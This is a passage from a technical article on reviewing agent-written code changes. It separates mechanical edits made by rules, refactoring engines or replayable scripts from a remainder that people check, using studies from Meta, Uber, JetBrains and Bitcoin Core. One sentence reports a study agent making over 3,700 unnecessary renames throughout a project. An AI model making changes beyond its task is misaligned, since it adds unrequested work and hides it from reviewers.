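The parts in brackets are placeholders that match any code, so `:[limit]` matches `5000` as well as `wait`, and the rule would multiply all the numbers that the tool had just converted. Requiring a name in that position excludes the numbers, but `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` is also a name, so the rule would still convert five calls twice unless another condition excluded the constant. Testing the rule on one call of each kind would reveal both mistakes.

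### Writing a rule from examples

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, tried this at Meta with the model Llama 3.1. Their rules are short Python programs that edit a syntax tree, and the model writes one as follows:

1. The model reads three pairs of programs, before and after a change, and describes the change in words.
2. It revises the description up to ten times, mostly to cover unusual cases.
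3. It writes a rule from the description and the examples.
4. The system runs the rule on ten pairs, including the three that the model has seen.
5. If the rule fails, the model receives the failing example or the error message and explains what went wrong.
6. It rewrites the rule with that explanation in view.
7. The cycle repeats until the rule passes all ten pairs or the model has made 50 attempts.

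Cummins and colleagues tested 16 kinds of change, from replacing `x + 0` with `x` to replacing a loop with a call to a numerical library. For each kind, they held back ten more pairs and ten programs that the rule should not change. They compared the rules with the same model rewriting each program directly.

Precision, based on exact matches with the expected program, was 0.95 for the rules and 0.60 for direct rewriting. Recall, the share of programs needing a change that received one, was 0.99 for the rules and 1.00 for direct rewriting. The rules had their lowest precision, 0.73, when converting a loop with a condition into a Python list comprehension.

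Smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts to produce a rule, but their finished rules worked about as well as the large model's, presumably because the bad ones had failed the tests. The smaller models did worse than the large one when they rewrote programs directly. Current models rewrite code much more accurately than Llama 3.1, so the gap in precision between rules and direct rewriting has probably narrowed. The case for rules now depends more on review time. The average rule had 34.4 lines, while the average program in the tests had only 11, so a reviewer checking a single edit would have had more to read in the rule than in the program itself.

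### Finding other ways to write the same code

A rule learned from an example often misses code that does the same thing in a different way. For example, all of these programs add up a list of prices:

```python
# the example
total = 0
for p in prices:
    total = total + p

# a variant that the example's rule would miss
total = 0
for i in range(len(prices)):
    total += prices[i]

# the replacement for both
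total = numpy.sum(prices)
```

*Unprecedented Code Change Automation* (Dilhara, Bellur and colleagues, 2024) describes PyCraft, a tool that asks a model for variants of the old code. On average, 65.5% of GPT-4's variants were wrong, so PyCraft checks their syntax, types and imports, then runs them against tests that the model also wrote. It also rejects variants whose structure differs too much from the original, such as `sum(prices)` when the original uses a loop. An older, deterministic program then infers a rule from each variant that passes.

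Dilhara and colleagues tried ten patterns on 200 Python projects. PyCraft found 2,000 places to edit, compared with 147 for PyEvolve, an earlier tool that doesn't use a language model. But it needed 580 variants, an average of fewer than four places per variant. A reviewer who had to read a rule for each variant would have saved little time.

Dilhara and colleagues sent project maintainers edits instead of rules. They submitted 86 edits that only PyCraft had found, in 44 pull requests. When the paper appeared, maintainers had accepted 72 of the edits, declined four pull requests, and were still reviewing the rest.

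### Linking rules together at Uber

Many changes also set off further changes. Companies often put a new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the feature on or off without a new release. Once everyone has the feature, the flag is no longer needed, but removing it takes several steps. In this invented example, the flag `newCheckout` is now permanently on:

```java
if (flags.newCheckout() || isTester) {
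    return newPage();
}
return oldPage();
```

One rule replaces the call to the flag with `true`. Another simplifies `true || isTester` to `true`, and a third removes the `if` because its condition is always true. The last line can no longer run, so a fourth rule deletes it, leaving only `return newPage();`.

Simple search-and-replace rules can't express this sequence well, so Uber built PolyglotPiranha. *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language for linking such rules. Each link specifies the next rule to run and where to run it, such as in the surrounding lines, the same file or the whole codebase. A rule can also pass on a name it has found, as when the rule that deletes a flag's definition passes the flag's name to the rules that remove its uses. Limiting where each rule runs prevents the third rule from rewriting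 every `if (true)` in the company's code.

Ketkar and colleagues report that Uber generated 4,881 pull requests with these rules over about six months. Reviewers merged 1,611 of them, which deleted 210,000 lines of dead code and migrated 20,000 lines. The results show what linked rules can do in a large company, but they don't measure how well a model writes such rules, because people wrote the ones Uber used.

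| Task | Pull requests | Passed automatic checks | Merged | Share of deleted lines left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing old flags, Android | 2,515 | 1,413 | 817 | 14.3% |
| Removing old flags, iOS | 2,186 | 1,309 | 614 | 4.7% |
| Moving to a new flag library, Android | 155 | 89 | 155 | 26.6% |
| Replacing a build plugin, Android | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% |

The last column is a remainder ratio, measured in deleted lines, but here people wrote the remainder instead of an agent. It covers only merged pull requests, which were probably easier than the rest. About three quarters of the merged flag removals needed no manual edits, while in a few others developers deleted more than 900 lines by hand, mainly whole classes that only the old feature had used. In the move to the new library, about three quarters of the pull requests needed manual work, averaging 92 lines each.

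Some companies have given this task to agents instead. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains why the delivery company DoorDash did so. DoorDash's programs access flags through wrapper code, some flags hold values other than true and false, and removing one can mean changing several files and their tests. Uber's rules also edit tests and follow a flag across files, so DoorDash could probably have written rules for part of this work, but each extra pattern would have made the rules longer.

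### Creating the examples as well

PyCraft and the Meta system both start from existing examples of a change. A team that wants to replace one library with another may have no examples. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to create them, and then an agent to turn them into linked PolyglotPiranha rules.

To create examples, SPELL has a small model, GPT-4o mini, invent 100 small programs that either library could support, such as a file encryption tool. The model writes five versions of each program with the old library. For each version, it then writes five sets of tests and five attempts at a translation to the new library. SPELL keeps an example only if the same tests pass on both the original and the translation and run at least 60% of the lines in each.

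A deterministic algorithm then compares the two versions, keeps what they have in common and replaces the parts that vary with placeholders. The resulting separate rules may be too broad or conflict with one another. An agent running GPT-4.1 edits the rules, links them, runs them on the old program and tests the result. It has ten steps to produce a set of rules that removes every call to the old library and passes the tests.

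Ramos and colleagues tried ten pairs of Python libraries and spent less than $100 on models for all their experiments. One pair produced no valid examples because the tests relied on data structures specific to the old library. For the other nine, the agent wrote working rules for an average of 61.6% of the examples, compared with 22.9% for Melt, an earlier tool given the same examples. The rate was 96.7% for two libraries that read and write JSON data and have closely matching functions. It was 13.3% for two libraries that fill in web page templates, partly because PolyglotPiranha can't edit code inside a text string.

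Ramos and colleagues also ran the rules on other versions of the same invented programs, because working on the original example is a weak test of a rule. At least one set of rules worked for 491 of 774 (63%). More than half of those successes came from the JSON pair. Without it, the rate falls to about 48%. For the two encryption libraries, it was 3 out of 46.

The researchers then picked the most suitable rules for each of 18 real projects and ran them. In ten projects, every test that had passed before still passed, though one of these had only one test and another only two. In three projects, over 90% of the tests stopped passing. Most failures came from incomplete migrations, in which the rules converted some uses of the library and missed others. SPELL can't handle a use that its examples don't contain, so an agent or a person would have to finish those migrations.

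### What newer models can do

*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (Allain, Blot and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 2,200 changes that people had made to Java and Python code. Given the code before and after each change, the model wrote a rule meant to reproduce it. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, is much newer than the models used in PyCraft and SPELL, though OpenAI has since released better ones.

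Between 68% and 100% of GPT-5.4's rules ran, depending on the dataset and the rule language. Many of the others failed because of formatting, such as an explanatory comment that the rule language doesn't allow. Of the rules that ran in one of these languages, Ast-Grep, 49% to 68% reproduced the human edit exactly. These results are modest given that the model had already seen the answer, but unlike the agent in SPELL, it had only one attempt and no test results to learn from.

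Allain and colleagues also counted how many places in each dataset the correct rules matched. For bug fixes, GPT-5.4's median rule usually matched only one place. For changes from one library to another, the median was between 2 and 12, depending on the rule language. Bug fixes tend to be specific to one piece of code, while a library's users call the same functions repeatedly. A high count isn't always good. The weakest model wrote hundreds of rules that matched repeatedly, but many of them were too broad.

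It is hard to infer from one example how broadly a rule should apply. A change from `fetch(url, 5)` to `fetch(url, 5000)` fits both a rule that multiplies every number by 1,000 and a rule that only replaces 5 with 5000. Allain and colleagues conclude that general rules often require the user to state what the change is for, and they recommend that a person stay involved.

*Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) describes BIGBAG, an agent that writes reusable rules to repair Java programs broken by a new version of a library. Like OpenRewrite's rules, these can check types.

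### When a rule saves time

A rule has a fixed cost, since someone has to review it and check its tests however rarely it applies. Suppose this takes F minutes, and a person needs e minutes to check one edit written freely by an agent. The rule handles a share c of the places that need the edit, and a person spends k minutes on each edit the rule makes. The agent writes the rest freely. For n places, the rule saves c × n × (e − k) minutes of checking, so it breaks even when

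n = F / (c × (e − k))

The table uses invented but plausible costs, with e set at 2 minutes and n rounded up.

| Assumption | F | c | k | Break-even number of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule handles every place, and nobody rereads its edits | 60 | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| The rule handles three quarters of the places | 60 | 75% | 0 | 40 |
| People skim each of the rule's edits for half a minute | 60 | 100% | 0.5 | 40 |
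| Both of these limits apply | 60 | 75% | 0.5 | 54 |
| The rule is simple enough to check in 15 minutes | 15 | 100% | 0 | 8 |

In the original timeout example, the agent had three calls left to edit. Checking those edits takes 6 minutes and a rule would take an hour, so they should stay in the remainder. Google's 12 memory-model fixes should stay there too, because each depends on how a particular program shares its data. Bloomberg's threshold of about 20 repositories for dedicated automation reflects the same kind of calculation, though with time measured in days.

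As a team writes rules for recurring edits, its remainder gets smaller but more varied. A reviewer can't rely on having just seen a similar edit, so the review time per edit may well rise as the remainder ratio falls.

The count of places where a rule applies should include future ones. Uber keeps a list of flags no longer in use and generates a pull request for each one added, so it keeps reusing its rules. The two sets of flag-removal rules total 1,810 lines, and with them Uber's tool removed about 190,000 lines, counting only merged pull requests. OpenRewrite's recipes are public, so the effort of writing them is spread across every company that uses them.

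Uber didn't get the full saving, because the teams that owned the code still reviewed each pull request. By the end of the study, 1,410 flag removals had passed every automatic check and were waiting for a reviewer. If people read a rule's edits as closely as an agent's, k equals e, and the rule saves no checking time however many places it changes.

### When the rule is wrong

A wrong rule makes the same mistake everywhere it matches, whereas an agent that edits calls individually and misunderstands one breaks only that call. The usual reply is that a repeated mistake is easier to notice, and that correcting the rule corrects every copy.

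Uber's experience partly supports the reply. Ketkar and colleagues examined 233 of the 1,979 flag removals that had failed automatic checks. In 171, the tool had left some of the cleanup undone, which caused a test failure or a warning. In 23, wrong rules had deleted code that the program still needed. In many of these, the iOS rules deleted a private function because they ignored its uses in other files. All 23 failed to compile, so nobody had to find the mistakes by reading the code, and one correction to the rules could prevent many of them.

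But the sample contained only pull requests that had failed a check, so it couldn't include a wrong deletion that compiled and passed the tests. Ketkar and colleagues don't report how many such deletions there were. SPELL's worst failures were also easy to notice. In one project, 16 edits stopped all 2,499 tests from passing. In the project with a single test, five edits passed, but passing one test is weak evidence that they were right.

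A rule that is wrong only in some contexts is harder to catch than one that is wrong everywhere, because a reviewer can check several edits without seeing a mistake. In the timeout program with 50 leftover calls, the rule without the last condition converts 5 of them twice. A reviewer who checks 5 of the 50 at random has only about a 42% chance of seeing a double conversion. If an agent made 5 unrelated mistakes in those calls, they would be just as hard to catch, but finding one wouldn't help the reviewer find the others. With the rule, a reviewer who finds one double conversion can search for every call in which `:[limit]` matched the same constant.

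Sometimes a reviewer can't find the problem by reading the rule or running its tests. Dilhara and colleagues ran each project's available tests before submitting PyCraft's edits. The maintainers of one project still declined an edit that switched their code to NumPy, the numerical library, because NumPy doesn't natively run on graphics processors. The rule worked as intended, and only someone who knew the project could tell that it shouldn't be applied there. A reviewer who reads a rule once, without checking where it was applied, would miss this kind of error.

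How easily a team can undo a wrong rule depends on the records it keeps. PolyglotPiranha lists every rule it ran, in order, with the lines each one matched, so a developer can find all the affected places. If the rule's edits are in their own commit and nobody has changed those lines since, the team can revert the commit and run a corrected rule on the old code. If an agent has already edited the same lines, reverting the commit causes conflicts, and someone has to work out which of the agent's edits still make sense.

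## Recovering the tool-applicable part from an edit already written

The systems described so far need a rule before the tool can make its share of the edits. A team can also start with code that an agent has already edited freely. A refactoring detector compares the old and new versions and lists the refactorings that would explain the differences. A refactoring engine, the part of a code editor that carries out named refactorings such as "rename method", then repeats them on the old code, and the changes it can't repeat are the remainder.

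This order suits agents because they often refactor without saying so. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. Commit messages are therefore a poor guide to which edits are routine.

### How RefactoringMirror works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues built a system of this kind, called RefactoringMirror, and describe it in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024). They first measured how often models break code when refactoring. They took 180 refactorings that developers had made in 20 Java projects, undid each one by hand, and asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to improve the result. Thirteen of GPT-4's 176 solutions were buggy, as were 9 of Gemini's 137. Most of these 22 changed what the program did, and four didn't compile. Both models are very old by late-2026 standards,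 so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

RefactoringMirror keeps the model's ideas but not its text:

1. The model rewrites the original file freely.
2. A detector, ReExtractor, matches up the pieces of the two versions and lists the refactorings the model made.
3. RefactoringMirror works out the details that an engine needs. If the model introduced a variable, for example, the engine needs to know where to declare it and which expressions to replace. ReExtractor doesn't supply this, so Liu and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for each type of refactoring.
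4. The engine in IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor, applies the refactorings to the original file.

The original file is P, the engine's output is T(P) and the model's version is F. A refactoring doesn't change behaviour, so T(P) should be a working program, and a team could test and commit it before looking at the model's other edits.

Liu and colleagues ran RefactoringMirror on the 22 buggy solutions, and three experts confirmed that none of the bugs remained. The models had made 35 refactorings in those files. The paper reports that RefactoringMirror repeated 33 of them (94.3%), but it also reports that the detector missed two and IntelliJ didn't support another, which leaves 32 (91.4%). The test didn't include the 291 solutions without bugs, so it doesn't show how much good work the method would lose on a typical edit.

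### A correct refactoring next to a bug

One of the 22 solutions was for JGit, a Java version of the version-control program Git. The method creates a branch, optionally from a given starting point. Slightly shortened, it read:

```java
Ref refToCheck = repo.findRef(R_HEADS + name);
boolean exists = refToCheck != null;

String startPointFullName = null;
if (startPoint != null) {
    Ref baseRef = repo.findRef(startPoint);
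    if (baseRef != null)
        startPointFullName = baseRef.getName();
}
```

GPT-4 turned this into:

```java
boolean exists = repo.findRef(R_HEADS + name) != null;

String startPointFullName = startPoint != null
    ? repo.findRef(startPoint).getName() : null;
```

The first change is a correct refactoring called Inline Variable, which removes `refToCheck` and puts its value where the code used it. The second, which the developer's version didn't contain, combines the two `if` statements into one expression and drops the inner check. If `findRef` finds nothing, it returns `null`, and calling `getName()` on `null` crashes the program.

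RefactoringMirror is designed to repeat the inlining and leave the `if` statements unchanged. The remainder is then only the second change, and its diff includes the deleted line `if (baseRef != null)`. A reviewer could find this bug without seeing the mechanical part, which was not true of the bug where the time limit was converted twice. Experiments are needed to show whether hiding refactorings makes reviewers more likely to find such bugs.

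But RefactoringMirror outputs only T(P) and discards the remainder. That is reasonable if the task was only to refactor, since an edit that no engine can repeat may not be a refactoring. If the agent was also fixing a bug or adding a feature, discarding the remainder would lose requested work. It can also lose a valid refactoring that the engine doesn't support. For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest showing users both RefactoringMirror's output and the model's version, and the diff between the two is the remainder.

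The engine's edits still need some judgement. Liu and colleagues point out that RefactoringMirror would repeat the renaming of a method to `m`, which is safe but makes the code harder to read.

Another approach is to keep the model's refactored code and repair it, as *RefactorAssist* does (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026). A program first restores missing imports and brackets, then an agent works through the remaining test failures. The share of refactorings that passed their tests rose from 68.4% to 80.3% after the first step and 93.4% after the second. This keeps more of the model's work, but no refactoring engine reproduces any of it, so a reviewer would have to treat all of it as the remainder. Tests that don't cover a missing starting point would also miss the JGit bug.

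*Refactoring Runaway* (2026) uses a detector to shrink the edit an agent has made to resolve a reported issue. The detector lists the refactorings in the edit, and a model judges whether each is necessary and safe. The model repairs those that are necessary but unsafe and removes the unnecessary ones, so a reviewer has fewer refactorings to read.

### How much of an edit a detector can explain

Detecting and repeating refactorings saves little reading if they account for only a small part of the edit. Someya and colleagues measured that part for 100 pairs of Java methods. The two methods in each pair return the same output for any input but have different code. In principle, then, a series of behaviour-preserving steps could turn one method (Left) into the other (Right). The researchers applied the steps they could identify to Left, which gave an intermediate version (Mid), and calculated

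Sim = 1 − |Δ(Mid, Right)| / |Δ(Left, Right)|

where |Δ| is the number of tokens added and deleted between two versions. If 40 tokens differ between Left and Right and 30 still differ after the steps, Sim is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The fraction is the remainder ratio in tokens, so a high Sim means a small remainder.

The detector was RefactoringMiner, which can recognise 102 types of refactoring, ten of which were usable on the pairs. A program applied eight of them automatically. The researchers applied the other two by hand because RefactoringMiner's output, like ReExtractor's, lacked the necessary details.

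| Method | Average Sim | Average remainder ratio (tokens) | Pairs with at least one usable step | Fully explained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of the detector | 0.200 | 80.0% | 42 | 2 |
| Names matched by hand, then repeated passes | 0.339 | 66.1% | 76 | 2 |
| 67 more operations, found and applied by hand | 0.775 | 22.5% | 100 | 53 |

Repeated passes helped because RefactoringMiner often fails to match two pieces of code that differ a lot. In one pair, it reported a changed parameter as one parameter removed and another added, and it missed a variable that the second method had inlined. It detected the inlining once the researchers had matched the names and applied the refactorings already found. Because a person supplied the names, the 0.339 is close to the best this detector can do.

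Most of the remaining differences were small rewrites that RefactoringMiner doesn't detect. One of the researchers defined 67 more operations to cover them, such as swapping the two branches of an `if`, replacing an `else` block with an early `return`, or rewriting `!(a && b)` as `!a || !b`. Nineteen of the 67 concern library calls. These operations raised the average to 0.775, but they can't save a reviewer time until someone builds a program that recognises and applies them.

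The 0.775 is also probably too high. Someya and colleagues drew the operations from the same 100 pairs they measured them on, and one person decided which edits each operation explained. A catalogue made this way fits its own examples better than new ones, and the study didn't use a second set of pairs to measure the difference.

The pairs differ from an agent's edits in ways that could raise or lower the result. They come from a collection of equivalent methods in open-source projects, not from successive versions of one program. Two programmers who solve the same problem separately may write code with little in common. An agent editing a method usually leaves much of it unchanged, so a detector might account for more of the agent's edit. But an agent's edit often changes behaviour too, and no refactoring can account for that part. The study also covered only single methods, while agents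 move code between classes and files.

The refactorings a detector finds also depend on which versions it compares. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, Chen and Hayashi (2026) ran RefactoringMiner on the history of 32 Java projects, first on each commit and then on groups of neighbouring commits combined into one. For every 100 refactorings it found in the individual commits, about 10 disappeared and about 6 new ones appeared when the commits were combined.

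Agents work in steps and undo some of their edits, so it makes more sense for a reviewer to compare the first and last versions than to go through each step. The combined change can contain a refactoring that no single step does, and it leaves out edits that were later undone. In one project, a developer copied a class into a new file and deleted the original in the next commit, so the move appears only when the two commits are combined. In another, a developer gave two expressions their own variables and removed the variables in the next commit, so the combined change includes neither variable.

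### Bugs in refactoring engines

RefactoringMirror replaces the model's edits with an engine's on the assumption that the engine's are safe. They usually are, but engines have bugs. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 bugs reported between 2005 and 2024 in the Java editors IntelliJ, Eclipse and NetBeans. In 185 of them, the refactored program no longer compiled, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently.

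One of the bugs was in IntelliJ, whose engine RefactoringMirror uses. The refactoring was Extract Method, which moves some lines into a method of their own:

```java
// before
if (c)
    System.out.println(x[0]);
else
    System.out.println("ok");

// after: the lines above are now inside g
g(c, x[0]);
```

The old code reads the first item of `x` only if `c` is true. Java evaluates a method's arguments before it calls the method, so the new code always reads that item, and the program crashes if `x` is empty. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in JGit, where code that had run only after a check now ran without it. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

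A bug in Eclipse's Push Down Method, which moves a method from a class to one of its subclasses (more specialised versions of the class), made a program print 20 instead of 10. The method called `super.k()`, which runs the parent class's version of `k`. The move left the text of the call unchanged, but the method now had a different parent class with its own `k`.

Python makes such mistakes harder to prevent, because a Python program often settles which method a call refers to only when it runs. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, examined 217 edits that the refactoring tool Rope had made to a library for processing text. They found 13 distinct bugs and reported them, and developers accepted 12 of the reports. One bug affected a list that converts every string it receives into a `Word` object,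 as in this simplified version:

```python
class WordList(list):
    def append(self, obj):
        super().append(Word(obj))

    def extend(self, items):       # Rope deleted this method
        for e in items:
            self.append(e)

words = WordList()
words.extend(["hello", "world"])   # Rope left this call alone
```

Rope should have replaced the call to `extend` with the loop inside that method. Instead, it deleted the method and left the call, which now runs Python's built-in `list.extend`. The program runs without errors, but the list contains plain strings. The diff shows three deleted lines but no edit to the call whose meaning changed.

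Neither study measures how often engines go wrong in everyday use, because Gheyi and colleagues started from bug reports and Oliveira and colleagues studied one tool on one library. A replay check would miss these bugs, because the same version of the engine would repeat them. Building T(P) and running the tests on it would catch the 185 compile errors and perhaps some of the 41 changes in behaviour. If a test fails at that stage, the agent's other edits can't be the cause.

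A model can also act as a second check. GPT-5.4 gave the right answer for 93.8% of the 226 bugs on its first attempt. But every case in that set is a bug, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would flag a correct refactoring. In the Rope study, a smaller model raised false alarms.

### Agents that call the engine themselves

Nobody needs a detector if the agent asks the engine to make the refactoring, because the agent's record of calls already shows which edits came from the engine. Several agents can now do this. Thoughtworks' *Code intelligence as agentic tooling* names Claude Code and OpenCode, which connect to language servers, programs that can find where code uses a name or rename it everywhere. JetBrains also lets outside agents use the refactorings in its editors, such as IntelliJ.

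*Refactoring made right*, an article about AWS's AI code editor Kiro, describes an agent that had to rename a function used in four files. When it edited the text directly, the agent updated some of the files but missed other references. A rename tool let it update all eight references and three imports in one call. The article gives examples like this but no measurements.

JetBrains' *Rider Hands AI Agents The Keys To Its Refactoring Engine* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 15 C# refactoring tasks. The model attempted each task about ten times, with and without access to the refactoring engine in JetBrains' editor Rider.

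| | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per task | 157.9 seconds | 26.6 seconds |
| Cost per solved task | $0.52 | $0.19 |
| Tool calls | 2,513 | 926 |
| Calls to a refactoring | 0 (none available) | 167 |
| Builds | 163 | 3 |

JetBrains sells the editor and chose refactorings with clear right answers, so the savings on ordinary work are probably smaller. The agent failed two tasks with or without the engine, and solved another only without it. Its most-used tool was `sed`, a command that edits text. The 167 refactorings were 18% of its calls, but this isn't their share of the edits, because many calls only search or read, and one refactoring can change many files. In JetBrains' example, a single call updated 4 files and 11 references.

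The drop from 163 builds to 3 accounts for much of the time saved. It also means the agent rarely ran the check that would expose most of the known engine bugs, so a team using this approach should build the result before anyone reviews it.

Some text edits remain even in a simple rename. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) tested agents on six renames that each affected several files, giving them a language server's list of references but not its rename command. The agents completed every rename with ordinary text search, but only 67% with the list, or 83% when it included the surrounding lines. With either version of the list, the agent missed a comment that mentioned the old name, because a comment isn't a reference. The test is small, but a rename command that follows references also leaves such comments for someone to edit as text.

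The engine also doesn't determine what to rename, which turns out to be the harder problem. *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in which one rename requires others. In Apache Flink, a data-processing system, a developer replaced the term "join hint" with "query hint", which took 24 renames and changed 280 places in 39 files. The developer deliberately kept the old term in methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, which other programs may call.

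Bellur and colleagues built CoRenameAgent for such work. It suggests renames one at a time, a developer accepts or rejects each, and IntelliJ carries out the accepted ones. The agent is not allowed to edit the source code directly. After a rejection, it adjusts what it plans to rename. A separate find-and-replace tool updates comments.

Using o4-mini, a 2025 model, CoRenameAgent suggested 53% of the 1,573 renames that developers had made in recent commits, and 45% of its suggestions matched those renames. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did worse on ten changes from Flink, even with access to rename tools. It found 27% of the renames, and only 21% of the ones it made were right. In a week-long trial, 20 developers using CoRenameAgent on their own code accepted 91% of its suggestions. This is far higher than the 45% match rate, but some of the suggestions that didn't match the original developers'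 renames may still have been good.

These results suggest that reading only the remainder may not be enough. Bugs aside, an engine makes each edit correctly, but the agent calling it chooses which edits to make. An agent in the same study made more than 3,700 unnecessary renames by replacing `doc` with `document` throughout a project. It used a script, but an engine could have made the same renames without breaking anything. They would then all have been in the mechanical part, and someone reading only the remainder would not have seen them.

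A reviewer would find the problem by reading the agent's calls, without reading every edit. Each call names a refactoring and gives its details, like the records that Bloomberg's model filled in. For the Flink change, the reviewer would read 24 old and new names instead of 280 edited places, and a public method on the list would be easy to notice.

The same approach could extend beyond refactorings. *Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026) proposes that agents make all their changes through operations on the whole program, including some that alter its behaviour. One operation adds a parameter to a function and updates every call, and another makes chosen lines run only under a given condition. A person would still have to judge whether the condition was right, but wouldn't have to check that the tool had inserted it everywhere it belonged.

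Pulo has tested the idea only on a single rename in an artificial program, with three runs per model. GPT-5.2 succeeded each time, using about 7,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). With the coding assistant Cursor, it used about 778,000 tokens, and its results needed small corrections. Pulo suggests that people might also find a list of operations easier to review than a diff, but has not tested this.

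## Bitcoin Core's scripted commits, which a machine replays

Since 2017, contributors to Bitcoin Core, the most widely used program for running the Bitcoin network, have published the scripts they use for many mechanical edits. The author runs a short script, commits the result and includes the script in the commit message so that an automated check can replay it. Edits that need judgement go in separate commits.

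People write both the scripts and the manual commits, so the project doesn't show how well an agent would write either. It is relevant here because the replay check shows which edits are mechanical, which nobody can tell from the finished code after a Java upgrade with GitHub Copilot.

### How a scripted commit works

Most Bitcoin Core contributors go by usernames. One of them, laanwj (2019), in *doc*, gives the steps of a simple rename. Bitcoin Core sorts its log messages into categories, and laanwj wanted to rename the category `db` to `walletdb`. One commit renamed the category itself. A second, scripted commit changed the constant that stands for it in the code, with a message along these lines:

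```text
scripted-diff: Change BCLog::DB to BCLog::WALLETDB

-BEGIN VERIFY SCRIPT-
git grep -l "BCLog::DB" src | xargs sed -i "s/BCLog::DB/BCLog::WALLETDB/g"
sed -i "s/DB          =/WALLETDB    =/g" src/logging.h
-END VERIFY SCRIPT-
```

The script consists of shell commands, the kind programmers type into a terminal. In its first line, `git grep` lists the files that contain the old name and `sed` replaces the name in each. The second line renames the constant in `logging.h`, where the program defines it. The two lines changed four files.

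The automated check, which theuni (2017), in *devtools/net*, introduced, works as follows:

1. It looks for commits whose title starts with `scripted-diff:`.
2. It goes back to the code as it was just before that commit.
3. It runs the script from the commit message.
4. It compares the result with the commit and reports a failure if anything differs.

The check fails if the author left out one of the script's edits or added an edit of their own. Contributors asked for the prefix in the title so that reviewers could not miss a scripted commit. Soon afterwards, *Improve commit-check-script.sh* (sipa, 2017) made the check also reject a commit that contains a script but lacks the prefix.

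The hand-written commits can help check the scripted ones. In the pull request that introduced the check, theuni's script replaced direct uses of a network connection's `id` with calls to `GetId()`. The next commit, written by hand, made `id` private, so code elsewhere in the program could no longer use it directly. If the script had missed such a use, the program would have failed to build.

The script also helps when other people change the code before the commit is merged and Git can't combine the two sets of edits. laanwj then discards Git's attempt and reruns the script on the newer code, which also converts any uses of the old name that others have added. laanwj points out that the result still needs a review.

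Reviewers can read one script instead of many changed lines. In *test*, l0rinc (2026) proposed shorter names for two functions used in Bitcoin Core's tests, and one scripted commit changed 270 lines in 51 files.

### What the scripts do

In May 2026, furszy (2026), in *scripted-diff*, sorted all 394 scripted commits in the project's history by the kind of edit they made. Some commits appear in more than one row of the table:

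| Kind of edit | Share of the 394 commits |
|---|---|
| Renaming something in the code | 73% |
| Changing the arguments of function calls | 14% |
| Replacing a fixed piece of text | 8% |
| Deleting lines or parts of lines | 5% |
| Updating copyright notices | 5% |
| Moving or renaming files | 4% |
| Updating references to moved files | 4% |
| Renaming namespaces (groups of names) or their members | 1% |

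About 95% of the commits fall within this small set of operations. Most of the scripts use `sed`, which appears in 335 of the commits.

These figures cover only changes that somebody had already found suitable for a script. furszy didn't count the project's other commits, so the analysis doesn't show what share of all Bitcoin Core changes was made without scripts. It does suggest that when simple text replacement makes the mechanical part of a change, that part will consist mostly of renames.

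### Rerunning the old scripts

A replay check's reliability depends on the script giving the same result each time it runs. Sjors (2024), in *Historical scripted-diff failures (trivial)*, tested this by rerunning all 313 scripted commits the project had at the time. All but six passed cleanly, and Sjors considered none of the six a problem.

Three of them had mistakes in the commit message, such as a missing hyphen in a marker. A fourth stopped because a file was missing. The fifth used a code formatter, and a newer version had presumably changed the output. The last printed errors but produced the right result.

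Sjors also found scripts that passed on Ubuntu Linux but failed on macOS, where a search command returned nothing. Running the same script on the same code may therefore not repeat an edit. A team that wants to replay its rules years later should also record the versions of the programs that the rules call.

The script that printed errors still produced a matching result, which hid a fault in the script. It was meant to add `total_` first to the name `unspendables_unclaimed_rewards` and then to the longer name `m_unspendables_unclaimed_rewards`. Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the first step changed both, and the second step found nothing to edit. hodlinator (2026), in *lint*, found that the script ran without errors if it matched only whole words. The loose match did no harm here, but it could have renamed something the author wanted to keep.

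The check had accepted such scripts because it compared only the resulting files. It would even accept a misspelled command if the commit also changed nothing. On 17 June 2026, the project merged hodlinator's one-line fix, which also requires the script to succeed. The contributor maflcko pointed out that this catches a failure only in the script's last command. A day later, in *lint*, maflcko (2026) proposed a stricter version that would also catch errors in earlier commands. By 20 June it had one approval, and the project had scheduled it for version 32.0.

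### Reading the script or the whole diff

furszy's analysis was part of a proposal to restrict the scripts, which started a dispute about how people review them. According to furszy, reviewers rarely read the full diff of a scripted commit. The practice began, in this account, because people tire when they review 200 lines of mechanical edits, and by about line 40 they start to accept patterns and skip lines. With a script, they can concentrate on a few lines and then go through the diff more lightly, looking for anything that stands out. furszy had no objection to that way of working. The concern was that a script with full shell powers can do more than edit code.

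Other contributors disputed the claim about reviewers. maflcko replied that reviewers must read the full diff, because a script may replace too much or too little, accidentally change the program's logic, or leave nearby comments that need rewording. stickies-v, who always reads the full diff, wrote that "a consistent change can still be wrong". l0rinc usually redoes the change independently and compares the result with the submitted version. For simple refactorings, l0rinc sometimes also compares the compiled programs to confirm that a rename hasn't changed how the program works.

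When theuni proposed the check in 2017, luke-jr objected that it would give people a false sense of security. Another contributor, jtimon, answered that scripted commits need review like any others and suggested writing this down.

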